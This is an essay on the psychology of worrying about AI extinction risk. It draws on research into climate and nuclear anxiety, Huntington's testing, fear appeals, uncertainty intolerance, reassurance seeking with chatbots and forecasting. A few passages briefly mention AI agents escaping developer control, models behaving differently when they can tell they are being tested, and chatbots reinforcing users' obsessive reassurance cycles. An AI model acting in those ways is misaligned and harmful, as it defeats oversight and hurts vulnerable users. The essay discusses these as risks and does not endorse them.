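Researchers often blur this distinction. *Scoping review*, a survey of the research on young people's climate anxiety, reports that terms such as "climate worry" and "climate distress" overlap, and that some definitions stress thoughts, others feelings and others how well people function. Research on nuclear war had the same problem. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, describes Diamond and Bachman's analysis of surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984. They found that "nuclear anxiety" was two things, concern and despair, with different patterns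 of answers.

*Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* followed young people for a year. Of these, 91% agreed that they were worried about the effects of climate change. When asked about particular emotions, they reported feeling "concerned" most strongly and "depressed" least. Their average distress score was 18.8 at the start and 18.2 a year later. Some may have got much worse while others recovered, but on average there was no sign that distress steadily builds up in people who go on living with a threat.

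### Good news, bad news and no news

Huntington's disease is an incurable, inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age and leads to death within 10 to 25 years. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Even before researchers isolated the gene in 1993, laboratories could often tell people that their risk was higher or lower than that.

*The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) followed 135 people in the Canadian testing programme for a year. Of these, 37 learned that their risk had gone up, 58 learned that it had gone down, and 40 had the same risk as before. Everyone had counselling before and after the test.

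People who got good news were less distressed at every check than before the test. Those who got bad news were not measurably worse on anything, and their distress and depression fell slightly over the year. The 40 who learned nothing definite reported lower well-being at every check than before the test, and after a year they were more depressed and had lower well-being than either of the other groups.

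Those still in doubt were the most distressed, even though their chance of getting the disease lay between those of the other two groups, so distress did not depend on that chance alone. One explanation is that a person with a definite answer can decide whether to have children and how to spend her savings, while someone in doubt, much like the forum reader, has to keep planning for two different lives.

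However, the people in the study had come for an answer, so those who didn't get one may have been disappointed rather than unable to bear uncertainty itself. Some of those without an answer may also have backed out of testing, perhaps because they were already more anxious. At least one of the differences after a year was barely statistically significant, and 37 people are too few to show that bad news is harmless. A year is also a short follow-up for a disease that may not start for decades.

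Later evidence is mixed. *Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington’s disease* attributes the distress of people at risk partly to uncertainty about whether they have the gene. But *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* cites a study that found no significant difference in well-being between people at risk and people who had taken the test.

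Many people at risk for Huntington's disease would rather not know whether they have inherited it. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington’s Disease Choose Not to Learn* describes a study of 1,001 people who had decided against finding out. Their two main reasons were that no treatment works and that they could never unlearn the result. Those who do volunteer for a test may find doubt especially hard to bear, which psychologists call intolerance of uncertainty. The Canadian results may therefore apply more to them than to people in general.

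### When fear leads to action

Fear is useful if it gets people to protect themselves. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why fear sometimes does this and sometimes doesn't. In the model, a person who receives a frightening message makes two judgements.

The first judgement is about the threat. In the example from *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*, someone asks how likely she is to catch Covid-19 and how badly it would harm her. If the threat seems small, she ignores the message and goes no further, as *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences* explains. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and moves on to the second judgement.

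That judgement is about efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether she could carry it out. If she thinks the answer to both is yes, she tries to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Otherwise, she tries to control her fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists ways people do this, such as avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or playing down the threat.

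*Appeal to fear in health care* describes three such reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953, long before Witte: people stopped paying attention, turned against the person warning them, or avoided and forgot the message. Some people who call warnings about AI a marketing ploy may be reacting in the second way. But people can also have good reasons to distrust a warning, and the model gives no way to tell a defensive rejection from a sensible one.

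The forum reader doesn't quite fit Witte's model, in which looking for information is usually a way to control a danger. A patient who reads about her illness, for example, may find a treatment. The forum reader wanted an estimate of p(doom) that would make her feel better, but no estimate could make her safer. She was trying to control her fear, although an observer would have thought she was facing up to the danger.

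Researchers disagree about how much efficacy matters. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages. On average, the messages modestly shifted people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour in the intended direction. About 61% of the people who received one scored above the comparison group's average, compared with the 50% expected if the messages had no effect. The messages worked better when they also told people how to respond, but the researchers found no conditions in which the messages backfired.

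Critics such as Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok think this verdict is too favourable. One of their complaints is that many studies measured attitudes or intentions, and people often don't do what they intend. In a 2013 review limited to experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour, they concluded that a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Very few experiments met their conditions, so their conclusion isn't secure either.

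Fear may not directly cause behaviour at all. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites psychologists who think emotions mostly influence what people think and what they learn from experience. On this view, knowing that someone is afraid isn't enough to predict whether she will run away or check the weather forecast.

An experiment on climate change shows why it matters what researchers measure. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short messages and exercises or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One message used "doom and gloom" to make people feel bad about the consequences of climate change. It raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other message did.

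The participants could then take on a harder task, searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they completed, the researchers paid for a real tree to be planted, up to eight trees. People who had received the gloomy message planted fewer trees than the control group. Among people who already doubted climate change, the message also reduced support for climate policies.

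Vlasceanu and colleagues consider it possible that the gloomy message made planting a tree seem pointless. They also point out that the messages that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest, so people may have run out of patience. When they allowed for the time spent, some of the messages still appeared to reduce planting. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, which used the same task, reports that making climate change feel closer increases people's motivation to make an effort, whereas messages of that kind reduced tree planting in the larger experiment. Both results concern a dull task in an online survey, so neither shows what frightened people do a month later.

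If the gloomy message's effects carry over to AI, we would expect warnings like Coxon's to spread very fast and lead to much less work. The Oxford experiment fits Witte's idea better, since the article that made regulation seem likely to succeed also won the most support for it.

### How AI differs

There is far more agreed evidence for climate change than for AI risk. Scientists have measured the warming, and participants in the 63-country study rated their belief in climate change at 86 out of 100 on average. In 1983, everyone also knew that nuclear weapons existed and had destroyed two cities. A person who is distressed about AI has to wonder whether the danger is real. She may also be lonelier, because a teenager who worries about the climate has plenty of company, while the forum reader's friends and family thought her fears were ridiculous.

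Fear of nuclear war is probably the closest comparison to fear of AI, because in both cases people fear that everyone might die at once, and nobody can calculate the odds from past cases. But the arms race eased, and many people became less afraid. Nobody knows whether anything similar will happen with AI.

The comparison with Huntington's disease is weaker, because the forum reader has no test result to wait for and nobody to counsel her. Everyone who worries about AI is in roughly the position of the 40 people whose risk didn't change, except that those 40 knew what their risk was. The people who decided against a test may be a better model for the forum reader, since they still don't know whether they will get the disease but have decided to stop trying to find out.

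She also has fewer ways to act than people facing the other threats. In 2022 nearly a quarter of the Czech students in *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* prepared for a nuclear accident, for instance by stockpiling food or finding the nearest shelter. People who worry about the climate can fly less or eat less meat, though 71.5% of the young Australians didn't believe their own actions were making a difference. She has no shelter to find against AI, and although she can write to her representative or join a campaign, she will probably never know whether it helped.

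This changes how one should judge the ways of coping in Witte's model. Health researchers call it maladaptive to control fear instead of the danger, because doing so usually means neglecting something useful. A smoker who calms himself by not thinking about cancer may keep smoking and die of it. But if the forum reader puts AI out of her mind for an evening, she is unlikely to neglect anything that would make her safer.

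## Why some people cannot stop worrying and others look away

The forum reader spent all her free time on AI risk, while her friends and family thought her fears were ridiculous. Psychologists have studied why some people can't stop thinking about a threat while others avoid it, though their research is mostly about illness, money and everyday worries.

### How worry goes round in a circle

In autumn 2026 a 32-year-old mother of three told The New York Times that she had thought about AI almost constantly for several days. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*, an Arabic version of the Times article, says this happened after she read the latest predictions of doom and learned that people were using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. She has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which distressing thoughts keep coming back (obsessions)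 and the person feels driven to do something to relieve them (compulsions). She compared the worry to a thorn in her shoe that kept pricking her while she was busy with other things.

Worry of this kind often runs in a cycle. It begins with an open question, such as whether AI will kill one's children. The question is unpleasant, so the person searches for an answer online, asks somebody, or goes over it in her head. She finds something that comforts her, but then a new doubt occurs to her. Perhaps the reassuring expert works for an AI company, or was speaking before the latest model came out. So she goes back to searching. The forum reader did this with the survey estimate of 5%, which almost reassured her until she thought of the experts who expected doom.

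The relief keeps the cycle going, because people tend to repeat whatever makes an unpleasant feeling stop. Suppose a woman's anxiety is 8 out of 10, falls to 4 when she reads a calm article, and is back at 8 by bedtime. She learns that reading articles helps, but she never finds out whether a walk would have lowered her anxiety just as much. Psychologists call it reassurance seeking when someone repeatedly looks for information or opinions to relieve anxiety and the relief soon fades. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, a case report from September 2026, notes that reassurance seeking reinforces distress in the long run.

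The AI argument keeps this cycle going because no test can settle it. The forum reader couldn't find a flaw that would let her dismiss it, and nobody could give her the proof that would let her accept the worst and come to terms with it. After each search, she could still tell herself that she just hadn't read enough yet.

Searching more can make the worry worse. Suppose one in ten estimates is terrifying, say above 50%. Someone who picks one estimate at random has a 10% chance of meeting a terrifying one, while someone who picks 30, about as many as the forum reader's imaginary doctors, has a 96% chance of meeting at least one. The 30 estimates give her a much better idea of what experts think on average, but she wanted to hear that she was safe, and one frightening estimate is enough to take away that reassurance.

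### Reassurance on demand

Other people usually limit this cycle. A husband will answer the same question once or twice before he gets tired of it. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that a chatbot removes this limit. It answers at once, often without a person's hesitation, and the user can rephrase her question until the answer fits her exact fear. *Your chatbot isn’t a therapist*, written by clinicians for The Straits Times, similarly argues that a relative's exasperation hurts but sometimes gets people to seek professional help, whereas chatbots never get exasperated.

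*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) examines 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD. Obsessions about AI appeared in 35 posts, 16 of which described existential fears, such as that AI would destroy the world. Using AI for compulsions appeared in 31 posts. One person who had switched to ChatGPT for reassurance suspected that their friends took the lack of annoying questions as a sign of improvement.

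Barkhuff sorted the posts alone and took the ones that the site's search ranked highest, so her counts don't show how common these problems are. Few posts described both an obsession with AI and a compulsion to use it, and her examples of that are about privacy and taboo subjects, not people repeatedly asking a chatbot whether AI will kill them. Some people probably do this, but because the chatbot is a product of the industry that frightens them, its answer gives them a new reason for doubt.

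Researchers don't yet know whether chatbots make anxious people worse. In 2026, Ashleigh Golden and Elias Aboujaoude proposed a model of how chatbots can perpetuate OCD and anxiety disorders. But Zaboski and colleagues say no study has yet tested whether a chatbot's reassurance stops people from learning that their fears don't come true.

Some evidence points the other way. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, had one AI model play people with psychiatric problems in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, while another scored the chatbots' replies. Of the five problems simulated, the replies were least concerning for OCD and most concerning for psychosis and mania. Of the six things the simulated users wanted, the replies were least concerning when they wanted reassurance. Newer chatbots generally did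 better than older ones, apart from xAI's Grok.

This is encouraging, but the conversations lasted at most ten exchanges, and a worry cycle can run for weeks. A chatbot could give kind, sensible answers and score well in every conversation, yet still keep the cycle going.

### Why some people find doubt unbearable

Some people who read that experts put the risk at 5% spend a month looking for a better number, but most don't. Psychologists explain part of the difference by intolerance of uncertainty, a tendency to find not knowing unbearable, whatever the odds. Carleton (2016), in *Into the unknown*, defined it as a lasting inability to endure the bad feeling caused by sensing that important information is missing. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires in which people rate how much they agree with statements such as "Unforeseen events upset me greatly."

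People who are intolerant of uncertainty treat possible bad events as unacceptable "irrespective of probabilities", according to Carleton, Weeks and colleagues in *Assessing the latent structure of the intolerance of uncertainty construct*. A fall in the risk of extinction from 5% to 1% would be excellent news, but it may do little to reassure someone who can't bear any risk above zero.

Michel Dugas and his colleagues at Laval University in Quebec developed the idea in the 1990s to explain generalized anxiety disorder, whose main feature is persistent worry. Up to 9% of adults have this disorder at some point in their lives, according to *Intolerance of Uncertainty and Emotion Dysregulation as Predictors of Generalized Anxiety Disorder*. *Revising the Intolerance of Uncertainty Model of Generalized Anxiety Disorder* describes their model, which adds three other things that keep worry going.

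One reason some people cannot stop worrying is that they believe worrying does some good. The mother in the New York Times report said she felt as if thinking about AI all the time would somehow keep her safe. Such a belief is hard to test against a danger like extinction, because each day she worries, the world doesn't end, and so the worrying never seems to have failed.

People who worry a lot tend to see problems as threats and doubt that they can solve them. Therapists usually treat this doubt as exaggerated, but a content writer who thinks she can't solve AI alignment is right.

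The remaining part of the model is cognitive avoidance, or steering one's thoughts away from whatever is most upsetting. Collecting figures for p(doom) may partly be a form of this. It keeps a person occupied with the subject all evening, but thinking about a percentage is less upsetting than picturing her children dying.

The evidence for the model is fairly good by the standards of the field. *From Uncertainty to Anxiety* reports that Dugas and colleagues found intolerance of uncertainty to be closely associated with worry, less closely with obsessions and compulsions, and only weakly with panic. This suggests that it isn't just a measure of general anxiety. A correlation can't show which comes first, and people who worry all the time will naturally say that uncertainty upsets them. But *Bidirectional relationships between intolerance of uncertainty and generalized anxiety among adolescents*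 reports that, in experiments, changing people's intolerance of uncertainty changed how much they worried. None of this research was about AI.

### Snakes and electric shocks

Uncertainty can be stressful even for people without an anxiety disorder. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), 45 healthy young adults played a computer game in which they saw one of two rocks and guessed whether a snake was under it. Whenever there was a snake, they got a painful electric shock on the hand, even if they had guessed right. A correct guess earned them five pence. Each person played 320 rounds. The chance of a snake under a given rock changed every 30 rounds or so, and could be 90%, 50% or as low as 10%.

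One might expect people to be most stressed when a shock was almost certain. In fact their stress was highest when they thought it was about as likely as not. It followed what the researchers call irreducible uncertainty, which for a believed probability *p* is:

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only 0.09 when *p* is 10% or 90%. The players' pupil size and sweating followed the same pattern as their own reports.

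The formula doesn't fit the forum reader very well. At 5% the uncertainty is 0.0475, about a fifth of its maximum, so someone who accepted the survey's estimate should have been fairly calm. She was troubled mainly by not knowing which estimate to accept, and that kind of uncertainty predicted stress less well in de Berker and colleagues' study. Their result fits the people at risk of Huntington's disease better, since those people knew that their chance was about even. The study also used small, brief shocks, which are very different from the death of everyone at some unknown date.

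Players whose stress followed the uncertainty more closely also guessed better. De Berker and colleagues think that stress may help people learn in a dangerous and changing environment. Players found out at the end of each round whether there was a snake. Someone who lies awake over AI may be just as alert, but she doesn't find out by morning whether she was right.

### When a possibility feels like a probability

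Another explanation of obsessive doubt, the inference-based account, traces it to reasoning. In this account, which the psychologists Kieron O'Connor and Frederick Aardema helped to develop, a person with OCD treats something she has only imagined as if she had evidence for it. For example, she can see that her hands are clean, but she concludes that they may well be dirty because germs are invisible, other people have touched the door handle, and she has read about someone who fell ill that way. These reasons are true in general, but they are not evidence about her hands.

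Going from "nobody can rule out that AI will kill me in three years" to living as if it will is the same kind of mistake. But the account is harder to apply to AI than to dirty hands, because no one can inspect the future the way they can look at their hands. Some worried people also have reasons for their estimates, such as surveys of experts. A therapist who assumed that all fear of AI confuses the possible with the probable would be assuming that the risk is negligible, which is the point in dispute.

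Strong emotion can make people neglect probability even if they don't have OCD. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid imaginary risks. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, they would pay $7 if the chance was 1% and $10 if it was 99%. The shock was 99 times as likely in the second case, but people would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid it.

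When an outcome frightens people, they tend to focus on how bad it would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect. He asked law students how much they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from drinking water. When the risk was ten times as large, they offered more, but far less than ten times as much. They also offered more when the cancer was described in gruesome detail.

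These payments were imaginary, and another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's 2001 experiments did not replicate when dozens of laboratories repeated it for a project published in 2018. In the original, most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star, but preferred a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of the money. The players in the snake game did respond to probability, perhaps because they had felt hundreds of shocks and non-shocks instead of just reading a number.

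If people do neglect probability when they are frightened, the forum reader was unlikely to find relief in a lower estimate. A drop from 10% to 1% should matter a great deal to what she believes and to how much she gives up because of AI, but it might hardly change how she feels at night. For the same reason, how frightened she is doesn't reliably show how likely she thinks the outcome is, since she may be terrified and still put the chance at 2%.

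It is reasonable to take a 1% chance of everyone's death very seriously, but it is a mistake to respond to it in the same way as to a 50% chance.

### The feeling of having understood

Worriers keep inquiring for too long, but people can also stop too early. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, Nguyen, the philosopher who wrote about cognitive islands, starts from the fact that nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need some signal that they have thought about a question enough. One signal they use is the feeling that the question has become clear. This usually works well enough, but people can have that feeling without really understanding, and someone who wants to stop others from asking questions can design a story to produce it. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which explain everything at once, and the simple scores that institutions use to rank people and schools.

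Experiments suggest that people can feel they understand more than they do. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then had them write out how the devices worked. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. If people can make this mistake about a zip, they can also make it about an argument about superintelligence.

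Both sides of the AI debate offer this feeling. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is clear, and once a person accepts it, much of the news seems to confirm it. "It's all marketing" is just as clear, and it explains every warning from an AI company, so a person who accepts it feels no need to examine any of them. The forum reader also had a clear story when she decided she had found a doomsday cult. She would have stopped inquiring on the first day if she hadn't gone looking for the moderate majority.

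Nguyen's worry about the clarity that scores seem to offer applies to p(doom) figures, which critics call guesses that look like measurements. Someone in the worry cycle feels that clarity only until she finds another figure.

### Reasons for looking away

People sometimes put off or refuse available information because they might not like it, which researchers call information avoidance. For example, investors look up the value of their shares less often when the market is falling. In one experiment, students could pay $10 to avoid having their blood tested for herpes, and about three times as many paid to avoid the test for the more dreaded type of the virus as for the less dreaded type.

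Excessive information seeking and avoidance may both come from being unable to stand not knowing. *Seeking certainty about Intolerance of Uncertainty* lists both among the responses to this intolerance. The same person might read about AI until three in the morning and then avoid the news for a month, which her friends might take for indifference.

People may also look away because they feel powerless. The sociologist Sherry Turkle told The New York Times that distress over AI resembles depression over climate change. The Week reports that she thinks people feel both that something is deeply wrong and that acting would be futile.

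*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people shun warnings of extinction because the warnings remind them of death. It even suggests that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message. It also suggests that people underestimate exponential growth, and that a takeover by machines is too far from their own experience.

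In an October 2025 study, 1,063 Americans judged 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and messages about existential risk did worst.

Ranking messages helps a campaigner choose a slogan, but it doesn't test whether people avoid reminders of death. One theme must come last, even if people find all of them compelling. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, though both are about death on a huge scale. In focus groups, the people who talked about children kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots, so reminders of death did not put them off. The results fit simpler explanations, such as that people respond to dangers they can picture, or that many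 of them don't believe AI will kill everyone.

The paper's own historical example supports the same conclusion. Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After*, a very blunt reminder of death, among the films that mobilized the public. They say it succeeded because people in 1983 could relate to nuclear war, since they knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

Trippenbach and Scala also have a stake in the matter, since they work for the Seismic Foundation and their paper is openly about how to mobilize the public to demand AI regulation. They treat the danger as established. Someone who is sure an argument is right will naturally attribute other people's indifference to psychology, and may not look hard for weaknesses in the argument.

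The research on death that they rely on has problems of its own. It comes from terror management theory, the idea that people reminded of their own death defend themselves by clinging to their values and worldview. In a famous 1989 experiment, judges who had first answered questions about their own death set an average bail of $455 for an imaginary prostitute, compared with $50 for the other judges. By 2010 psychologists had published more than 200 experiments on the theory, and most seemed to support it.

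Then 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants tried to repeat one of the classic studies, in which Americans who had thought about death more strongly preferred someone who praised their country to someone who criticized it. They found no such effect, even when psychologists behind the original work helped. One failure doesn't refute a theory, and its defenders have disputed the analysis. But the replication was large, and the published successes may overstate the evidence for the theory if psychologists tended not to publish their failures. Even if the theory is true, clinging to one's values after a reminder of death is different from avoiding the reminder.

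### Using psychology to win the argument

Explanations like these are easy to use against people who disagree. A sceptic can say that people fear AI because they can't tolerate uncertainty, and a believer can reply that people dismiss the danger because they can't face death. Both may be right about some people, but neither explanation shows whether AI systems will have the goals their makers intended, or whether anyone could switch them off.

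A person's reaction to an argument is usually weak evidence of whether the argument is sound, because the reaction is about as likely either way (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Suppose a listener can't stop thinking about any argument that predicts her children's deaths, as long as she can't refute it. If she is new to the subject, she can't refute most of the bad arguments either, so her sleeplessness is almost no evidence that this one is good. Another listener turns off a podcast about such an argument after five minutes, but he would have done that whether the rest was brilliant or nonsense.

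Someone's reaction to an argument can affect how far she should trust her own estimate of the risk. If her estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 5% to 40% during a week when she slept badly and learned nothing new, she has no reason to keep the higher figure. Someone who has avoided the subject for a year may feel sure that the danger isn't real, but he is calm because he hasn't examined the arguments.

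## Habits for judging the claim and living with the answer

If a person writes down her estimate of the risk and her reasons for it on a calm day, she can reread the note when her estimate jumps during a bad week and check whether she has learned anything since. The forum reader had collected dozens of other people's estimates, but her post doesn't mention one of her own.

Suppose she sits down on the last day of 2026 and fills in a sheet of paper:

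1. Claim: by the end of 2036, AI will have killed everyone.
2. Premises: companies build systems far more capable than people; one of them ends up with the wrong goals; its makers fail to correct it; it can overpower humanity; it leaves no one alive; competition stops developers from waiting until they have solved these problems.
3. Where informed people differ most: whether the makers would fail to correct it, and whether it could overpower humanity.
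4. Reading: for the claim, Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Against it, the essay *AI as Normal Technology* by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think ordinary safeguards can keep such systems under control.
5. My range: 0.5% to 10%.
6. What would raise it: AI agents escape their developer's control, and people need more than a week to stop them. What would lower it: outside evaluators find that new models misbehave less than last year's, even when the models can't tell that it's a test.
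7. Next review: 30 June 2027. No searching until then.

She marks those two premises because Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether a failure would grow until humanity lost control. Both sides expect companies to build very capable systems, so reading more about that can't help her choose between them.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, but researchers have tested several of the habits in it.

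### A date and a number

Experts usually give figures for the whole century or for no particular period, while she wants to know about the years she is planning for. The expert estimates left someone in her position with a range of roughly 1% to 20% for this century. Take 10% as an example. If the danger were the same in each of the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, the chance of a catastrophe in the first ten would be:

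1 − 0.9^(10/74) = 0.014, or 1.4%

But many people who fear AI expect the danger to come with the first systems that outdo humans, so nearly all of it could fall before 2037. She guesses that half the danger falls in those ten years, so she halves both ends of her range. A friend who guessed differently could reasonably write down 0.2% or 15%.

Training can make people somewhat better at such estimates. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) gave some volunteers about 45 minutes of training in probability. The training covered looking for similar past cases, averaging several estimates where they had them, and watching for overconfidence. The volunteers then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

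Each forecast got a Brier score, which measures how far it was from what happened. For a question with two possible answers, the formula is:

score = (p − x)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − x))²

Here *p* is the forecast probability of the event, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way.

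In the first year, untrained volunteers who worked alone had an average error score of 0.44 in the first week of a question, and trained ones averaged 0.40. The gain was small, but the training took only 45 minutes and its benefit lasted for months. Volunteers who could see the range of other people's forecasts did better than those who couldn't, and teams that discussed their forecasts did better still. This supports starting from surveys of many experts instead of from the one who most recently frightened her.

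The evidence is weaker for a question like hers. Every volunteer had a university degree, the average question stayed open for 102 days, and only questions that were eventually resolved counted. Forecasters could look up how often prime ministers lose office, but she has no agreed list of past cases and won't find out how good her estimate was in time to improve the next one.

### Reading one advocate and one critic

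People tend to be less critical of evidence that supports what they already think. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. Telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible helped less than having them ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. The forum reader can do this with both of her writers. When a step in the book seems obvious, she can ask whether she would accept equally loose reasoning from Narayanan and Kapoor.

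Later results are less impressive. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested the technique on people whose first impression of a supplier was too favourable. Those who considered the opposite put their chance of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74% for the others, but some of their other ratings hardly changed.

Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, gave 293 current and future German police officers a real Dutch murder case in which a court had convicted an innocent man. The officers gave a first answer, then read evidence that the man could hardly have reached the scene in time. Some were told to list ways the evidence contradicted their answer, and the others to list ways it supported their answer. Both groups thought the man about equally likely to be guilty, but those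 who had looked for contradictions were more likely to suggest further steps that might prove them wrong. Considering the opposite may therefore change what the forum reader looks for next more than it changes what she believes.

It could even mislead her. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* offers two explanations of why the technique works. People may split the difference between two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and settle for a middle answer. The midpoint between "AI kills everyone by 2037" and "it doesn't" is 50%, so someone who started at 2% and vividly imagined both could end up far higher without having learned anything. She should look up the surveys first, then adjust her estimate from there in response to the two writers.

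She could also try to think of the counter-arguments herself, but a novice is unlikely to think of the best ones. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes an experiment in which people learned that a study they had just read about was invented. Giving them three ready-made arguments for the opposite view helped them give up what the study had led them to believe. This is encouraging for anyone about to read a critic, but these people knew their original evidence was fake, and nobody can tell her that the evidence about AI is fake.

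### Deciding in advance what would change her mind

If she could foresee that she was going to become more worried, she should already be more worried now. Her present credence should equal the average of her possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

credence now = P(event) × credence if it happens + P(no event) × credence if it doesn't

Suppose her best single guess is 4%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious escape by the end of June, and she would go up to 8% if one happened. Then six months without one should bring her down to 3%, because 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4. If she would stay at 4% after six quiet months, her guess today should already be 4.8%. People who worry a lot may easily get this wrong, since they tend not to notice when nothing bad happens.

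She shouldn't expect any single event to settle much. In the eight-week study of worriers and sceptics, answering even the best questions anyone could find would hardly have narrowed the gap between the two groups.

Carlsmith applied the same rule to himself in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had put the risk above 10% for about a year and had expected AI to improve quickly. Yet he felt more worried when he saw what the latest chatbots could do. If he had fully believed his own forecast, systems he had expected shouldn't have alarmed him so much. He thinks his feelings lagged because they responded mainly to what he could see, while he had reached his estimate by abstract reasoning. He advises people to imagine living alongside far more capable machines and to take the risk as seriously now as they expect to then.

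This is good advice for someone who feels less alarm than his beliefs warrant and whose work may affect the outcome. The forum reader has the opposite problem, and vivid imagining would probably make it worse. She can still learn from Carlsmith that how alarmed she feels may be far from what she estimates. If a new model frightens her in March, she can check whether it did anything she hadn't already allowed for in December.

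### Stopping until June

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts from the same tournament and found that people who revised their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate. This seems to count against a long break from searching. But an ordinary evening's news will hardly ever shift a ten-year forecast with a range as wide as hers, whereas a week's news can matter a great deal to a question that closes in three months. Frequent revisers may also have been more diligent in other ways.

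An event big enough to be on her list will reach her through the headlines or a friend, and she can then bring the review forward. Otherwise she does the review in one afternoon in June. If she had been reading for three hours an evening, stopping will have freed more than 500 hours by then. The rule has to cover chatbots and forums as well as news sites, because asking for one more opinion is also searching.

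Psychologists have tested a shorter version of this habit. Krzikalla, Buhlmann and colleagues (2024), in *Worry Postponement From the Metacognitive Perspective*, recruited 82 patients who had either generalized anxiety disorder or a severe fear of illness. About half had two sessions with a therapist, a week apart. Between sessions, they were to postpone any worry until a set time later that day and then worry for no more than half an hour. The others waited for treatment.

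Treated patients with generalized anxiety went from 63 to 54 on a worry scale that runs from 16 to 80, while those on the waiting list went from 65 to 62. By the researchers' standard, 40% of the treated patients recovered, compared with 9% of those who waited. Among the patients who feared illness, the treated ones ended up no better than those who waited, but this group had only 35 patients and the treated ones had started out worse. Still, the forum reader, who felt as if 30 doctors had given her different diagnoses, may have more in common with this group. An earlier trial, whose therapists explained the exercise differently, found no effect on worry in patients with generalized anxiety, and no patient in either trial put off a worry for six months.

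Trials of limiting the news have had mixed results. In one, researchers offered several hundred Americans an incentive to avoid all news for a week and found no measurable effect on their mental or physical wellbeing. But news had made up only about 3% of the web pages participants visited, so most of them had little to give up, unlike someone who spends all their free time reading about AI.

Other studies found clearer effects. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Participants were happier and saw more of their friends and family, but knew less about the news. *Brief exposure to social media during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that as little as two minutes of Covid news made people feel worse than a control group, though the effect may have been equally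 brief. *The Mental Health Impact of Daily News Exposure During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that following the news raised both people's worry and their optimism about the pandemic on the same day. *The up-down-up pandemic news experience* cites a Dutch survey in which people who avoided the news had slightly better mental wellbeing.

She may not need to give up the subject completely. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some people gave up their phones for a week and others used them for an hour less each day. Both groups felt better, but four months later the benefit was larger among those who had only cut down. If the same is true of AI news, a short summary once a month might be easier to keep to than a complete ban.

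### Plans for both futures

A better estimate is worth looking for only if it could change what she does. Even at the top of her range, she will very probably live to need her savings, so she should keep saving. Her estimate would have to be far above that range, at 90% for instance, before it made much sense to stop.

The table compares saving and some of her other choices in both futures.

| Choice | If AI kills everyone by the end of 2036 | If it doesn't |
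|---|---|---|
| Saving each month | She had a little less to spend | She has money if she loses her job, and later for her old age |
| Getting help with her mental health | She enjoyed the years she had more | She enjoys many more years |
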